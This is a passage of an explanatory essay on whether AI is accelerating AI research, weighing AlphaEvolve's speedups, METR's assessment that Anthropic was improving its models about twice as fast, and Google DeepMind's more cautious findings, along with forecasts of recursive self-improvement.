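| A matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini | 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent |
| A routine for "attention", a central operation in language models | Up to 32.5 percent faster |
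| Multiplying two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers | 48 multiplications instead of 49, the first improvement since 1969 |

The second row is the closest to self-improvement, because Gemini models shortened the training of Gemini models. It also illustrates a bottleneck. If a 23 percent speedup in one routine saved only 1 percent of the total, that routine accounted for roughly 5 percent of training time. Eliminating it entirely would have shortened training by only about 5 percent. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1 percent.

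AlphaEvolve saved engineers months of work on routines used to train AI models. But people chose the tasks and wrote the tests, and a faster routine makes training cheaper without making the trained model more intelligent. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and estimated that each cycle of the feedback loop took months.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

By 2026 AI was doing a much larger share of the work. The most detailed measurement is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.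 METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence METR could publish was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Cunningham and colleagues also used. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

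That interval understates the uncertainty, because the result also depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. One of METR's explanations for this lower figure is that Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration was only catching up. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

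METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If that means 80 percent of the extra speed, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, instead of twice the old rate.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster to the same degree. In a review of an earlier Anthropic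 risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

People can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer. The tools have improved greatly since, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

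Even if the figure of 12 were right, the company's overall speed might only have doubled. Suppose AI makes some of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. By the formula used earlier for a fast thinker who has to wait for experiments, overall speed doubles if the unchanged part originally took 45 percent of the time.

Counting code has a similar problem. Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, analysed what Anthropic's rising code output implies about its research. If every project needs a fixed amount of other work, and that work used to take half of everyone's time, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. A larger rise therefore means people are using code differently, for instance to try many more ideas. One reader described this at another company, where staff tested more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

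### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR admits that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster.

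That reason is plausible, but it leaves outsiders relying heavily on METR's judgement. The blogger thezvi suspects, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published part. It may, but nobody outside the two organisations can check, and evidence that can plausibly be read in several ways could also weaken the case.

Anthropic's own statements had been more cautious. Its public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than 2x, but according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version gave a central estimate of just under 2x and called a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of July 2026 had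 already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this risk.

Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, read the assessment alongside Anthropic's safety policy and wrote, in a comment that thezvi quotes, that the company seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood in relation to that policy.

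### Google DeepMind's figures

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on a new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. It also found that AI is automating some parts of the work but that people remain involved.

*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that AI wrote more than 75 percent of Google's production code. But about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person's contribution, and people remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had gone wrong. The assessment also drew on a survey of only 12 senior staff.

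DeepMind tracks its progress with an index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April 2026 and by 0.118 afterward, a 30 percent increase that was not statistically significant. The new model, Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, especially with only about half a year of data. METR also considered an increase as low as 30 percent plausible for Anthropic, so the two companies' results conflict less than they seem to. And DeepMind's comparison would miss any speedup before April.

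The share of code changes that DeepMind's staff handed over entirely to AI rose from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September. It would take more than eight years to reach 100 percent if it kept gaining 0.88 points a month, but about two if it kept growing by the same percentage each month. Two data points aren't enough to show which projection is closer, and the last few percent may be much harder to hand over than the first.

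Google's leaders sounded more excited than the company had in its safety report. The same week, co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting on recursive self-improvement, because Gemini models were helping to create the next Gemini. In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models' abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He added that people would continue to oversee the process.

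Google released several models that autumn, so the situation may have changed in those six weeks. Kavukcuoglu may also have been using "self-improvement" loosely, to cover any help from AI. Companies have reasons to sound advanced in interviews and reassuring in safety reports, so the tone of either is weak evidence. The October report is better evidence for the period it covers because, unlike the interview, it is backed by published measurements.

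### Tasks with a score, and tasks without one

METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks with answers that are easy to check. AI has improved extremely fast at these. Anthropic describes a test in which an AI must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had effectively solved the test.

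METR was less sure how far the acceleration extends to broader and vaguer tasks, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's report. METR warned that the index might overestimate the acceleration because it focuses on checkable tasks. But METR also had evidence that the index might underestimate it, since the index had sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

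At the largest scale, a company can afford only a few full training runs, so someone has to judge which ideas deserve one before seeing the results. AlphaEvolve avoided this problem because it had a quick test for every program it tried. Google DeepMind found that people still choose the research directions and design the experiments, which is consistent with this difference. But the finding doesn't measure how well AI would do if it made those choices itself.

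Good judgement may matter less if experiments take little computing. An AI with poor judgement could try a thousand small ideas and keep the ten that work, much as natural selection does. How well this works depends on whether results from small models carry over to large ones. When they do not, a bad choice can waste months of computing.

### One more tool, or fewer people?

Someone who shares Chollet's view can see most of these results as civilization using its tools to make better tools, as it always has, with AI as the latest tool. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, not by contributing on its own. According to McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI can't yet, by itself, make the most important contributions to training a model. No system has passed the strict test, so step 4 has not been refuted.

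But the results fit badly with Chollet's other claim, that civilization's progress is roughly linear and that better minds will not change this. If progress on Anthropic's index were linear, its slope would have stayed the same, but METR found that it had roughly doubled. One year of results from one company is weak evidence against a claim about centuries, and an index of checkable tasks may exaggerate progress in general. Still, Chollet's critics predicted this kind of acceleration, caused mostly by AI.

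Others think it matters little that people still direct the work, because people direct less of it each year. thezvi thinks a simple extrapolation of the trend puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and quotes an estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that Claude could be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027.

AI systems are doing a growing share of the work, but neither that nor a doubled pace of progress amounts to an explosion. A company that doubled its pace and stayed there would make as much progress each year as it used to make in two. An explosion requires the pace to keep rising, which depends on the returns to research, *r*. After one year, a one-time doubling looks the same as the start of an explosion. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about this several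 times during the assessment.

The human share of the work could also shrink for a long time without reaching zero. If AI did 99 percent of the work and people still had to make the remaining decisions at their old speed, those decisions would limit the pace of progress. Whether people keep that role depends partly on how well AI learns to judge which research to pursue, and partly on whether companies hand those decisions over.

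According to iXBT, specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind estimated for an October 2026 report by the firm Gladstone AI that full recursive self-improvement would begin within 3 to 12 months. OpenAI itself has a later target of March 2028 for an AI researcher that can advance the field, The Indian Express reports.
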